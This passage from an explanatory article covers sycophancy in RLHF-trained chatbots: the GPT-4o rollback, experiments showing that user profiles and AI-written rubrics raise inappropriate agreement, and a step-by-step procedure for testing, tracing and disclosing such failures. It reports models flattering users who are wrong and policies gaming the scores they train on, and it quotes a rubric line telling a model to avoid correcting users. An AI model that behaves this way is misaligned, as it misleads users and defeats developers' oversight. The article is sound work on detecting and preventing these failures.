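- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

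The changes to the launch process address the failure more directly than the earlier promises. Someone can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that misleads them. Personalisation could make the problem worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, all 14 models they tested inappropriately agreed more often, by an average of seven percentage points. The profiles were synthetic, and letting users choose a chatbot's personality is a different feature, but developers should test both.

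Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that experts saw no easy fix for the sycophancy. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its repairs and hadn't arranged for independent verification. By 2026, OpenAI's contractors were checking ChatGPT's replies for sycophancy, so the people giving feedback had at least received the written standard.

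### A procedure for revising the specification

The GPT-4o episode and the audits suggest an order of work.

1. Write the tests before training. For each important criterion, collect prompts on which it decides the right answer, and set a pass mark while nobody has a result to defend. A test for sycophancy might have 200 prompts in which the user is wrong. If the model gives in on ten, the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. The developer also needs prompts in which the user is right, because a model that contradicts everyone would pass the first set. If the product gives the model a memory or a user profile, the tests should too.
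2. Keep one standard out of the reward. A policy can learn to game any score that it trains on, as the work on rubrics showed. The held-out standard should differ in substance, for instance by using claims that specialists have checked, and the developer shouldn't consult it every day. Choosing the best of 50 versions by the same test is also a form of optimisation.
3. Ask people who had no part in the work. These reviewers read the model's answers alongside the behaviour specification. The developer decides in advance what happens if they object while the numbers look good. A reasonable rule is that the launch waits until a named person has answered the objection in writing.
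4. Release to a few users first, and measure more than whether they like it. OpenAI's A/B test asked users much the same question as the thumbs-up button, so it could hardly reveal that the button was rewarding the wrong thing. Reviewers could instead read a sample of conversations, with users' consent, in which someone asked for advice.
5. Trace each failure to its source before changing anything.
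6. Record every change with its date, its reason and the test results before and after. OpenAI tested its changes one at a time and then released them together. With four changes, a developer can train the combined version and four more that each leave one out. If sycophancy falls when the users' ratings are missing, it has found at least part of the cause.

The fifth step needs the instructions, the verdicts and the reward model's scores for the same kind of case.

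| What the developer finds | Likely source | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions don't cover the case | The criteria | Add a clause and an example, then have raters judge a sample again |
| The instructions are clear, but the verdicts go against them | The raters, or what they could see and check | Improve training, time, tools or choice of raters |
| The verdicts are right, but the reward model scores the case wrongly | Too few comparisons that separate the criterion from things like length | Collect pairs that differ only in that criterion |
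| The reward model is right, but the policy still fails | Other rewards, their weights, or too much optimisation | Reweight the rewards, add training prompts or stop earlier |

If OpenAI's explanation is right, the GPT-4o update belongs in the last row. Rewriting the rater instructions wouldn't have helped much, because the main signal was already discouraging sycophancy and another reward outweighed it.

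A failure can also start with an AI judge's rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 appealing values, chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble. The rubric for social harmony included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on each rubric and another on a rubric for the opposite value. A separate grader, not used for the reward, found inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of answers from models trained on the original values and 36.9% from those trained on the opposites. The difference was small, but it went the same way for all 20 values and grew throughout training. Someone who compared the rubrics with the behaviour specification could have removed that instruction before training.

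### What an outsider would need to see

Everything so far depends on the developer wanting to find its own mistakes. In 2023, a group of researchers who had surveyed the problems of RLHF proposed a list of disclosures that would let other people look for them. On human feedback, they asked developers to report

- how they selected and trained raters,
- how they chose the examples that raters judged, and how they kept out deliberately corrupted data if the examples came from the public,
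- what type of feedback raters gave, such as comparisons or scores,
- how they checked quality and how consistent raters were with one another.

For the reward model, the researchers wanted developers to disclose the loss function, the treatment of disagreement between raters, and the results of tests, including attempts to make the model fail. For the policy, they wanted similar tests, with particular attention to dangerous abilities such as deceiving people. They also wanted details of pretraining, audits, expected risks and plans for monitoring the system after release. They accepted that some details could help people misuse the technology, and suggested sharing those privately with auditors.

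In 2026, developers publish much more about their behaviour specifications and safety tests than about their rater guides and preference data. OpenAI and Anthropic both have public specifications, and big releases come with system cards that describe safety tests. But the public knows about OpenAI's current rater guides mainly because someone leaked them. Lambert noted that even open models come without full, documented human preference data.

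That gap makes it hard for outsiders to trace a failure. If a chatbot flatters its users even though its published specification forbids it, they can't tell which row of the table above applies. The developer could change this with a partial release. Given the rater instructions and 1,000 comparisons that include each rater's individual verdict, an auditor could run the check on length and agreement in a few days.
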